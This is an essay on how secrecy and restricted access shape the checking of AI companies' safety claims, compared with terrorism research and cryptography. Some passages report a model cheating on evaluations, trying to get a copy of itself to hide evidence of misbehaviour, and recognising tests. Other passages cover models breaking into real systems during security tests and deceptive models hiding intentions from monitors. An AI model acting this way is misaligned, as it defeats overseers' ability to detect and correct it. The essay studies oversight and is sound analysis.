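Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, covered its models as of July 15, and included an updated threshold for automated AI research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company would cross this threshold when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The new report therefore directly addressed the possibility METR had raised in the spring, that AI might speed up research without fully automating it.

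In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

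The public statement may have been literally true, but it was misleading. Most people would take "not yet" to mean the company was still some way from the threshold, when its own estimate was almost at it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought the models might well have crossed the threshold. An academic could have asked Anthropic for its exact estimate, but couldn't have worked it out from the public text.

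METR also published a much larger study that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and interviews. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

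Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. METR had checked Anthropic's claim, but nobody else could properly check METR's work. Outside checking matters here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's team disagreed about the answer.

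The other autumn review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, drew on less information. They examined Anthropic's argument about misaligned models using only the internal risk report, so they could judge whether the argument made sense but couldn't check whether the underlying data were right.

### How blocked reviews distort the picture

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. As a made-up example, suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, of which four are unfavourable, and companies block half of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see eight reviews, and only two are unfavourable:

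2 ÷ 8 = 25%, instead of 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

More generally, if a share *u* of all reviews is unfavourable and companies block a share *b* of those, the share of published reviews that is unfavourable is

*u*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ub*)

If companies blocked all four, the figure would be zero, and readers might conclude that everything was fine.

Readers could judge the evidence much better if they knew that ten reviews had taken place. With two unfavourable reviews published and two reviews missing, they could work out that the true share of unfavourable reviews was between 20% and 40%, instead of assuming it was 25%.

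Anthropic could have vetoed METR's spring review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. Nobody has shown that a company blocked one of METR's reviews, so this example illustrates how a company could do so but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

METR's Frontier Risk Report studies the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. For the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and to private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of waiting for it to release a particular model.

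The companies couldn't veto the public version, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information. When a company redacted or anonymised its own private information, METR mentioned this only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

A company could also withdraw without the public finding out, up until it approved the use of its private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names four participants, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. METR was open about this arrangement, which probably made companies more willing to join. But the arrangement hides the number that readers in the made-up example needed.

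METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to the assessment, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It said this was partly because it depends on good relationships with them. Most careful writers would cut a weak, minor criticism anyway, but they should cut weak praise just as readily, and readers can't check whether METR did.

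### When testing the finished model is not enough

A test of a finished model shows how it behaves during the test. This is often enough to measure its abilities, if it performs as well as it can. The test is much less useful for finding out whether the model has learned to hide bad behaviour, because a well-behaved model and one that hides it well could get the same result.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave if it thought nobody was watching. If such a model would fail the test 80% of the time and a harmless one would always pass, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. But if the deceptive model can recognise the test and always passes too, the chance is still 10% after a pass.

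METR raised this problem in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often that METR couldn't robustly measure its abilities, but the cheating was easy to see. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour.

That is only partly convincing, since a company can catch clumsy cheating and still miss something subtler. OpenAI had told METR about incidents where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw the model reason about being evaluated. If a later model appeared to cheat less, that could be because it behaved better or because it hid its cheating better.

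METR said that traditional pre-deployment testing could not settle this question, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. They would want to know, for example, whether the company had trained the model to stop writing suspicious thoughts in its chain of thought. If so, the model might have learned to hide the same intentions. METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had avoided this kind of training, but it got that information from OpenAI.

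OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An academic who tested the public model after its release would have known even less than METR, which had OpenAI's incident reports and a version of the model without some of the usual safeguards. The academic could still have measured how often the public model cheated. But METR suspected that the rate depended partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a rate measured in a university might not apply to the agents OpenAI's staff were using.

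Studying only public models can also give a misleading picture of AI progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models could be read as showing a single jump in ability, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. That reading became hard to believe once METR's study added results for unreleased models.

The effect on the overall estimate was smaller. According to thezvi, including the newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, both well within METR's range of uncertainty (1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders may therefore have had a fair idea of how much progress had sped up, but less reason to expect the faster pace to last.

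### Is anyone repeating work?

The separation probably leads to duplicated work, but nobody has counted how much. Duplication is hard to count because a university team can't find out whether a company ran the same experiment last year if the company never published it. The clearest examples involve tools and methods. Apollo Research built its own testing software before switching to the UK institute's Inspect. Anthropic's survey had leading wording and too few possible answers, problems that textbooks on questionnaires warn about. An hour with a survey researcher would have taken much less time than METR's nine-week review and could have caught these problems.

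Repeated work can be useful. If a company and a university measure the same thing separately and agree, everyone can be more confident in the answer. This only works if both publish, and if the university didn't copy the company's method along with its mistakes.

### What separation protects

Academics and other outsiders who have signed no agreement with a company can criticise it as harshly as they like. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, criticised Anthropic's August report from its public text. One complaint was that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't. Nobody at Anthropic could have vetoed this criticism, and thezvi had no privileged access to lose. Giving every good critic inside access would make some of them better informed, but it would probably also soften their criticism.

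Secrecy is easiest to defend when publication would increase the danger. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that redactions made METR's November study harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the company's research would give others a "roadmap" for going faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious argument if rapid progress is the danger.

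Withholding information for safety is also convenient for Anthropic, because it would want to keep anything that could help a rival move faster secret anyway. McCandlish also cited commercial sensitivity. Outsiders can't tell how much a company would have withheld for safety alone. But METR examined this question in 2025, when Anthropic asked it to comment on redactions to the sabotage report. The redactions were relatively small, and METR thought they struck a reasonable balance.

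Evaluators have to protect this information too, and they are obvious targets. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping secrets in fewer places reduces this risk, but Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on the opaque judgement of a few people.

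The last benefit is speed. METR published its findings a week after finishing its work at Anthropic on October 29, whereas peer review could have taken months. But its review of the August risk report still appeared almost four months after the date the report covered. By the time its review of the February report came out in May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the report's conclusions did not apply.

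Work published quickly can also contain mistakes. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had accidentally left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly.

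Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. No outsider could have noticed the gap from the July announcement. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A slower first search might have caught all four incidents, but the public would have heard about them all about six weeks later.

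## What can be learned from terrorism research and foreign-policy scholarship?

Terrorism researchers have argued about a similar separation for decades. Intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence, and academics rely on what they can find elsewhere. Foreign-policy scholars complain instead that they publish a great deal about war and diplomacy but officials seldom seem to use it.

Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and sociologist, knows both sides of the first dispute. He was a CIA case officer for seven years and later worked for eight years with the US intelligence community, where he saw classified reports on terrorist threats every day. After the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, journalists asked him what leads a person to turn to political violence. He knew of no answer that either academics or analysts agreed on. In *The Stagnation in Terrorism Research*, Sageman (2014) blamed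 this lack of agreement largely on how the US government had organised the work.

### Sageman's argument

The first premise is that intelligence analysts have the data. They can see intercepted messages, interrogations and field reports that no academic will ever read, but in practice most of them rely on short summaries written by someone else. Sageman compared some summaries with the raw material and found that much was missing. Some summaries had turned a joke between friends into a "desire to become a suicide bomber".

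The second premise is that analysts lack the methods and the freedom to make good use of what they have. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agencies hired thousands of young graduates and trained them in-house. Few had a graduate degree in social science. Sageman often saw them look for evidence that supported a suspicion and ignore evidence against it. They also tended to forget how rare terrorists are, which can ruin even a good warning sign. As a made-up example, suppose 100,000 people boast about violence and ten of them will act. A sign that picks out nine of the ten, and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, gives about 1,000 false alarms. The share of flagged people who are dangerous is then

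9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Sageman knew of no attempt by the agencies to measure how often their own indicators raised false alarms.

Political pressure made this worse. Analysts get blamed for failing to predict an attack but rarely for predicting one that never comes, so it is safer to sound alarmed. More than a dozen agencies have to agree on the wording of an important report, which tends to remove anything original. Politicians also influence which questions analysts work on.

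According to the third premise, academics have the opposite problem. They have the training and the time, but they depend on newspaper stories, official leaks and prosecutors' documents. Sageman compared them to scholars during the Second World War trying to study the German army from Allied and Nazi propaganda and leaks. Historians wrote much better studies half a century later, when they could read documents written by the soldiers. The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland can show how often and where attacks happen, but it contains little information about how the attackers became violent.

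The last premise is that the US government paid for a great deal of research but kept the detailed evidence classified and would not pay academics to collect public evidence systematically. One contracting officer asked Sageman, "Why should I fund the gathering of publicly available information?" A large share of the money went to national laboratories and computer scientists, who built models of terrorist networks and decisions. Sageman worked on almost a dozen of these projects and thought they had failed because nobody had good enough data to test the models.

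Sageman concluded that analysts "know everything but understand nothing", while academics "understand everything but know nothing". His claim is narrower than the article's title, because it concerns only why people turn to violence and leaves out research on the history of terrorism, its consequences and how to counter it. He also praised some academic case studies and fieldwork.

One of Sageman's own observations complicates the argument about secrecy. In the United States, the evidence that prosecutors present at a terrorism trial becomes public. Sageman thought this evidence was more detailed and reliable than anything else on terrorist plots, including what analysts normally see. Yet he had never seen academics collect trial transcripts and use them systematically. The transcripts are incomplete because judges exclude some evidence, but secrecy can't explain why academics neglected the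 part they were allowed to read.

### What Sageman wanted to change

In the article, Sageman asks for little more than the release of non-sensitive data and better conversations between the two groups. Later in 2014, he made more specific suggestions in an interview with E-International Relations. He suggested that the government could give selected academics security clearances or invite them to spend a sabbatical year inside an agency. It could hire trained social scientists, as it already hires physicists and mathematicians for its laboratories, or send its analysts on a graduate course in research methods. It could also pay outside teams to challenge its findings.

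He wanted conferences to change too. At the ones he knew, each academic spoke for about 15 minutes to an audience of intelligence staff who said nothing, for fear of giving away a secret. The speakers went home without knowing whether anything they had said was useful.

The United States had done better before. In a shorter version of the argument for The Chronicle of Higher Education, Sageman pointed out that the government had built up university centres for Russian studies early in the Cold War, and that well-known academics moved in and out of government jobs, so his ideas were fairly conventional. The methods course could even have been taught without sharing any secrets. But he didn't explain what academics with clearances could publish, which many of them would want to know before applying.

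### The replies

The journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* printed several replies to Sageman's article in the same issue. Anderson (2014), in *Readings*, called the article provocative, "even polemical", and the replies vigorous.

In *Some Things We Think We've Learned Since 9/11*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2014) reviewed the research since 2001 and found steady progress. Jessica Stern of Harvard also thought that researchers understood the main issues better than before, though she agreed with Sageman that governments held detailed data that academics needed. Stern and the psychologist John Horgan had already objected to Sageman's *Chronicle* piece in 2013. They cited the Global Terrorism Database as evidence of progress, according to *Terrorism Research Has Not Stagnated*, a notice from START, the consortium that runs the database. Sageman could reasonably have answered that he had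 already found a list of attacks inadequate.

The journal's editor, Max Taylor, was also more positive than Sageman about the literature. His reply, *If I Were You, I Wouldn't Start From Here* (Taylor, 2014), takes its title from an old joke about asking for directions. The subtitle of *No Easy Day* (Schanzer, 2014) refers to "government roadblocks" and to political violence as an "unsolvable problem". If the problem really is unsolvable, the lack of an agreed answer is poor evidence that researchers have stopped making progress. Criminologists have learned a good deal about ordinary crime even though people still disagree about its causes.

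Alex Schmid, who had been reviewing terrorism studies since the 1980s, gave the most positive assessment. Silke and Schmidt-Petersen quote him in *The Golden Age?* as saying that the field had "never been in better shape than now", despite "much pretentious nonsense".

Sageman answered his critics by again asking governments to share more data, according to Cision's *A New Paper Argues for Change in Terrorism Research*. By then the two sides were partly arguing about different things, since Sageman had asked whether anyone could answer one hard question and most of his critics were judging the field as a whole.

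### What researchers found when they counted

Silke and Schmidt-Petersen looked at the 100 most-cited journal articles on terrorism as of June 2013. Of these, 63 had appeared since 2001, even though older articles had had longer to collect citations. More than half of the 100 had two or more authors, compared with about a fifth of the articles in the two main terrorism journals in the years after 2001. This is encouraging, but thousands of people entered the field after 2001 and cited one another, so growth alone could explain a rise in citations.

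Schuurman (2018), in *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016*, tested the complaint about data more directly. He and five assistants recorded the sources and methods of all 3,442 items that nine terrorism journals published in those ten years. Excluding book reviews, editorials and similar items left 2,552 pieces of research. Of these, 53.8% used at least some primary data, meaning first-hand evidence such as interviews, court files or terrorists' own writings. The share rose from 48.1% in 2007 to 59.5% in 2016.

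A change in the mix of journals doesn't seem to explain the improvement. An earlier review of the two oldest journals found that over 80% of their articles in the late 1990s used only second-hand sources. In Schuurman's count, 57% of research in one of those journals and 47% in the other used primary data. The share of research using primary data also rose when he excluded another journal that publishes many articles by counter-terrorism practitioners, who can draw on first-hand experience.

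The table gives the main methods Schuurman found. Nearly all the articles also discussed earlier literature.

| Main source or method | Share of research articles |
|---|---|
| Earlier literature and documents only | 39.2% |
| Interviews | 15.8% |
| Databases | 8.0% |
| Several kinds of source | 8.0% |
| Terrorists' speeches and writings | 7.8% |
| Online content | 4.2% |
| Surveys | 3.0% |
| Fieldwork | 2.6% |
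| Archives | 2.1% |
| Court documents | 1.9% |
| Experiments | 0.6% |
| Clinical assessments of terrorists | 0.1% |

Schuurman defined primary data very broadly, counting a single short telephone interview as well as years of fieldwork. The data didn't have to concern terrorists. For example, a study of how newspapers report attacks could count the newspapers as a primary source. He acknowledged that a stricter definition would give a very different picture. About 78% of the articles contained no statistical analysis of their own, and three-quarters of the authors contributed only once in the ten years.

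Schuurman concluded that terrorism research had "begun to flourish", but he also thought that researchers were still a long way from confirming any explanation of why people become terrorists. Academics had far more evidence than Sageman's article suggests, but they still couldn't answer the question he cared about.

In *Talking Stagnation*, Morrison (2020) analysed interviews with 43 guests on *Talking Terror*, a podcast about terrorism research. Most of them were more optimistic than Sageman. According to *From Gates to Grids*, a paper from the Singapore research institute RSIS, they had noticed better access to data and more people with training in several disciplines. The interviews show what established researchers believe about their own field, and few of them are likely to think they have wasted their careers, so Schuurman's count is the better evidence.

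### How academics got round the secrecy

Sarah Knight works at a British defence research laboratory and David Keatley at an Australian university. Their 2019 paper, *How can the literature inform counter-terrorism practice?*, reviewed what researchers had published in the five years after Sageman's article. Knight and Keatley agreed, partly because of Schuurman's figures, that a lack of empirical studies was no longer a particular worry. But they found that governments still rarely gave researchers data or helped them to get it, so most of the improvement had happened without the change Sageman thought essential.

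Academics had instead built case files from news reports, biographies and court documents, and interviewed current and former extremists. Some have also used online material, such as an archive of Reddit posts from 2005 to 2019, to study the far right. Governments helped indirectly by paying for the University of Maryland's database. Its compilers objected in Good Authority to the label "government data", because a university collects and maintains it. The US Justice Department was also funding a collection of federal terrorism court records that researchers could use, which would finally address the neglect of trial evidence.

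One of Knight's studies shows the limits of this approach. Her team wanted to compare violent and non-violent extremists in Britain, including both people who acted alone and members of groups. Three researchers read every case file and sorted the people into types. They dropped 16 of the 56 cases because they couldn't classify them. Only seven of the remaining 40 were non-violent people who had acted alone. The files ranged from 428 to 5,257 words, and the long ones were mostly about violent attacks, because journalists had written more about those.

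This unevenness matters a great deal when researchers study why people turn to violence. They need to compare people who became violent with similar people who didn't, and newspapers rarely cover the second group. Public sources also often omit plots that the police stopped early or that the plotters gave up. Governments may have records of both. A study of successful attackers alone might find that most were angry about a war, but millions of people who never hurt anyone were angry about the same war.

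Researchers could apply to the prison service to interview terrorists in British prisons. Even with its approval, they needed the support of governors, psychologists and the staff who managed the prisoners, any of whom might be too busy or see no point in the research. After that, they still needed the prisoner's consent.

Government departments also do their own research and often don't publish it. Knight and Keatley warned that academics may therefore spend years on a question that officials have already answered or no longer worry about. Knight was well placed to know this as a government scientist, though the article gives no example.

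Academics also keep data from one another. Schumann, van der Vegt and colleagues surveyed 75 terrorism researchers for *Towards Open and Reproducible Terrorism Studies* and found that they liked the idea of open science but worried about sharing sensitive material. Some had obtained their data under confidentiality agreements that would have prevented them from sharing it.

Martha Crenshaw, a political scientist who published her first article on terrorism in 1972, told CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US Military Academy at West Point, that there were now so many databases that "we can barely list them". But she said governments still classified too much, and academics had known more about official thinking in earlier decades. She also said academics could help officials by summarising public research, which analysts are too busy with classified material to read.

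The evidence about analysts is much weaker than the evidence about academics, whose journal articles anyone can count. Sageman's account of analysts' poor methods rests mainly on what he saw himself. A different Morrison notes in a 2023 doctoral thesis, *The Disconnect Between Academia and Practitioners*, that hardly anyone had asked the professionals on either side about their relationship.

### Do officials use foreign-policy scholarship?

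Foreign-policy scholars worry less about secret data than about whether anyone in government reads their work. The political scientist Alexander George described this problem in *Bridging the Gap* (1993), using American policy towards Iraq before and during the Gulf War as his main example.

George argued that officials need three kinds of knowledge. To deter an attack, for example, they need a clear idea of how deterrence is supposed to work, which is by convincing the opponent that attacking will do it more harm than good. They also need to know when deterrence has tended to succeed or fail. And they need an accurate picture of the particular opponent, because a threat that frightens one leader may provoke another. Scholars can supply much of the first two kinds and some of the third. They can't tell an official what to do on a particular day, and George didn't think they should try.

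Paul Avey and Michael Desch later surveyed current and former senior US national security officials for *What Do Policymakers Want From Us?* (2014). About a quarter of the people they approached responded, 234 in total. Many of the officials said they followed academic research. They tended to find studies of particular regions, case studies and policy analysis useful, and found formal mathematical models and heavily statistical work much less useful.

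Officials who enjoy academic research were probably more likely to answer the survey, so it may overstate how much academic research officials read. It also measured what they liked, which may differ from what would have improved their decisions. For example, a statistical study could be correct and important even if officials find it unreadable.

In *Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019), a history of American social science and national security, Desch argued that scholars did useful work for the government during wars and the early Cold War, but that their disciplines increasingly rewarded sophisticated methods over practical value.

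Critics of this view reply that scholarship often influences officials indirectly. A diplomat may learn a theory at university and use it 20 years later without remembering who thought of it. The sociologist Carol Weiss called this gradual effect "enlightenment" in the 1970s. Avey and Desch doubted that much research influenced officials this way, but their survey can't rule it out, because people are bad at remembering where their ideas came from.

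Other scholars think closeness to government is itself a danger. Christopher Hill, a British scholar of international relations, warned in 1994 of the "siren song" of policy relevance. Academics who want ministers to listen may start choosing questions that ministers like and avoiding conclusions that would end the relationship.

Something similar happened in terrorism research, where officials and academics worked together but officials chose the questions. After 2001, the US government wanted to know how al-Qaeda recruited people, and money went to research that assumed the group had secret recruiters in Western mosques. According to Sageman, more than a decade of searching turned up no such recruiters apart from undercover FBI agents. His own research found that people mostly joined through friends and relatives. Knight and Keatley warned that a government's interest in one kind of terrorism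 tends to spread to researchers, and noted a shortage of studies on the far right.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

None of these scholars was writing about AI evaluation, so the parallels are inferences. The table's column on terrorism research draws on Sageman, Schuurman, and Knight and Keatley. The column on AI draws on the evidence on testing and access from developers and evaluators, except for the entry on bias. That entry and everything in the last column are inferences.

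| | Terrorism research | AI evaluation | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the private evidence | Governments | Mostly developers | Yes |
| Insiders' methods | Few analysts had training in social science | Many evaluators use research methods | Only partly |
| Insiders' likely bias | Towards alarm | Often towards reassurance | It may be reversed |
| Evidence open to academics | Interviews, court files, online posts | Public models and open weights | Yes, but academics are better off in AI |
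| Repeating an observation | Usually impossible | Easy, if the researcher can use the model | No |
| Who is under examination | Mainly people outside the agency | Often the company that holds the data | No |
| Groups in between | Research institutes without detailed intelligence | Evaluators with private access | No |

Sageman's description of academics fits AI quite well, but his description of analysts doesn't. METR and the UK institute publish their methods and take statistics seriously, and developers employ many scientists. Insiders still make the sort of mistake he had in mind, as Anthropic did with the one-sided follow-up to its employee survey. But the people involved could have known better, so a course in research methods would probably help AI companies less than Sageman hoped it would help intelligence agencies.

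AI researchers' biggest advantage over terrorism researchers is that they can repeat their observations. An academic can give a model the same task a thousand times, then change one word and run it a thousand times more. A terrorism researcher can't rerun a person's life with different friends. Knight's team had only seven non-violent people who had acted alone, and no way of finding more. A university studying AI can create as many comparison cases as it can pay for. It can also train two copies of an open model differently and see which one misbehaves.

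This advantage doesn't extend to models that academics can't use, and repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises it. Terrorism researchers face a similar problem, because a prisoner who hopes for early release has good reason to tell an interviewer a flattering story.

Conflicts of interest are also less of a problem in terrorism research, because intelligence agencies mostly study other people. Agencies do have reputations to protect, and Sageman complained that the Justice Department used convictions from sting operations to justify the operations. But an analyst writing about al-Qaeda has no reason to make it look harmless. A developer testing its own model has a stake in the result, because a bad one could delay a very expensive release.

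Intelligence analysts exaggerate threats because they will be blamed for an attack they missed. AI companies may tend to err in the opposite direction because they have a commercial reason to play risks down, although they may also exaggerate what their models can do, which impresses customers and investors. Outsiders who check a company's safety claims should therefore look hardest at the reassuring ones.

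For the same reason, some of Sageman's remedies would be riskier in AI. A professor on sabbatical at OpenAI would be studying the company itself, while using its computers and perhaps hoping to return, whereas one at the CIA would be studying the agency's enemies. A sabbatical at OpenAI could still be very useful, but only with firm publication rights, which Sageman hardly discussed.

The closest parallel to METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports is paying outside teams to challenge official findings. Terrorism research had few organisations in a position like METR's. Sageman said that research institutes such as RAND in the United States and RUSI in Britain lacked detailed intelligence, just as universities did. AI companies have gone further by giving some independent evaluators access, but this has done little for academics.

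George's three kinds of knowledge suggest a better way to divide the work. Academics could study when tests give the right answer in general, for example by training models to hide an ability and checking which tests still detect it. Evaluators with private access could then apply the best tests to a particular unreleased model. Avey and Desch's results are less useful here because the people who read AI evaluations are often engineers, who are unlikely to be put off by equations.

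Academics can also do more with public material, as terrorism researchers eventually did. Companies' own safety reports are much like the trial transcripts that Sageman saw nobody using. METR could have made more than half of its criticisms of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report from the published text alone. A university could keep a public database of AI failures, much as the University of Maryland does for terrorist attacks. It would probably have the same weakness of showing how often things went wrong but not why.

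Waiting for the archives to open is a less promising option. Historians could study the German army properly after 50 years and still learn something important about it, but a safety researcher who obtained a company's training logs in 2076 would learn about models that had been out of use for half a century. The company might also not have kept the logs.

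## How did cryptography and computer security deal with the same problem?

Intelligence agencies were once far ahead of academics in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes. The main agencies were the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and its British counterpart, GCHQ. Unlike most intelligence on terrorism, some of their secret work on cryptography has since become public, so outsiders can check who knew what and when.

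### What GCHQ discovered first

In the 1960s, people generally assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, so armed forces had to distribute and guard huge numbers of keys. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it.

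James Ellis of GCHQ got the idea for non-secret encryption from a wartime Bell Telephone report, in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line. The receiver could subtract the noise, but an eavesdropper couldn't. In 1970, Ellis proved that written messages could be protected in a similar way. His number theory was weak, as he admits in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, so he left others to find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found more.

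In Cocks's method, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and publishes only their product, *N*. The sender turns a message *M* into

*C* = *M*^*N* mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. With the tiny primes 3 and 5, *N* is 15, and the message 7 becomes 13. The recipient, who knows the primes, can work out from 13 that the message leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. Only 7 fits. An eavesdropper who sees 15 and 13 has to find the primes first, which is easy for 15 but extremely hard for a number hundreds of digits long.

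Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the public-key idea in 1976 without knowing about GCHQ's work. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the RSA method. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made its discoveries independently.

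GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea and more than three years ahead on a practical method. Its secrecy may have protected something in those years, but after 1977 any foreign government could read about the method in a library. Another two decades of secrecy could have protected little except the details of how GCHQ used it.

The public might have had the technology a few years sooner if GCHQ had published, though few people outside government wanted encryption in the early 1970s. The academics also explored ideas the insiders had missed. Ellis says nobody in his closed community had anticipated a scheme that Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle based on the "knapsack problem", although the scheme turned out to be weak.

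### The hidden strength of DES

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to protect the messages that cash machines send to a central computer. In 1977, the cipher IBM developed became a US government standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

The designers of the Data Encryption Standard already knew about an attack that academics now call differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. Some patterns turn up more often than others, and the attacker uses these to work out the key.

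The attack works because of a simple piece of algebra. At each stage, DES mixes part of the message with part of the key, using an operation written ⊕ that compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For two messages *a* and *b* and a key *k*,

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The unknown key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages before knowing anything about the key.

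IBM's team knew this by 1974 and chose the cipher's internal tables to resist the attack. The team published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design DES, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because the attack worked on many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if IBM had published it.

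Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the same attack in 1988 and published it a few years later. Even their improved version needed about 160 trillion chosen messages to break DES, so IBM's precautions had worked well.

This secret lasted about 16 years and was probably worth more to the NSA than public-key cryptography was to GCHQ, though Coppersmith doesn't say whose codes the agency broke with it. The secrecy hurt people who designed ciphers without knowing about the attack. In 1988 and 1990, outsiders used early forms of the method against two versions of FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese company NTT.

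Secrecy also led many people to suspect that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in DES. The Senate's intelligence committee investigated and reported in 1978 that the agency had not tampered with the design, according to an NSA letter that Abernathy (1992) published in *The NSA Papers*. Some of the NSA's suggested changes seem to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

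But the critics were right about the length of the key. Citing declassified documents, Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in Stanford's magazine that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key had 256 times fewer to try than with 64 bits. In 1979, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, had publicly denied that the agency weakened DES.

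Outsiders couldn't tell that the secret design rules were reassuring and the secret negotiations over the key were not. Similarly, readers of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report couldn't tell which of the missing details would have eased their worries.

### Sending papers to the NSA

Once academics were making their own discoveries, the NSA could no longer keep cryptography secret by staying quiet. In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers that it might be breaking arms export law. He gave only his home address, and the NSA said he had acted on his own. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

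The following spring, the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons, and withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

The NSA feared that published research would give foreign governments codes it couldn't break, show them the flaws in the codes they already used, and expose American equipment that stayed in use for decades. Inman first wanted a law to restrict the research, but an internal NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", and he fell back on a voluntary scheme.

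In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group of nine to design the review process. The members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that they rejected compulsory review partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. None of them had sought a security clearance for the task.

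Under the scheme, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objections as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors could still publish even if the agency and the committee objected.

Davida cast the group's only vote against. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge useful for real codes, that a voluntary system could become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to justify more controls. Although he had a personal grievance by then, these were sensible worries.

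The scheme turned out to be milder than he feared. By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. By 1984, it had reviewed about 200 and challenged nine; the authors changed six and withdrew three, according to *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 report for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. A panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, found no lasting chilling effect on research, though it noted that some authors had agreed not to publish (ACM, 1994).

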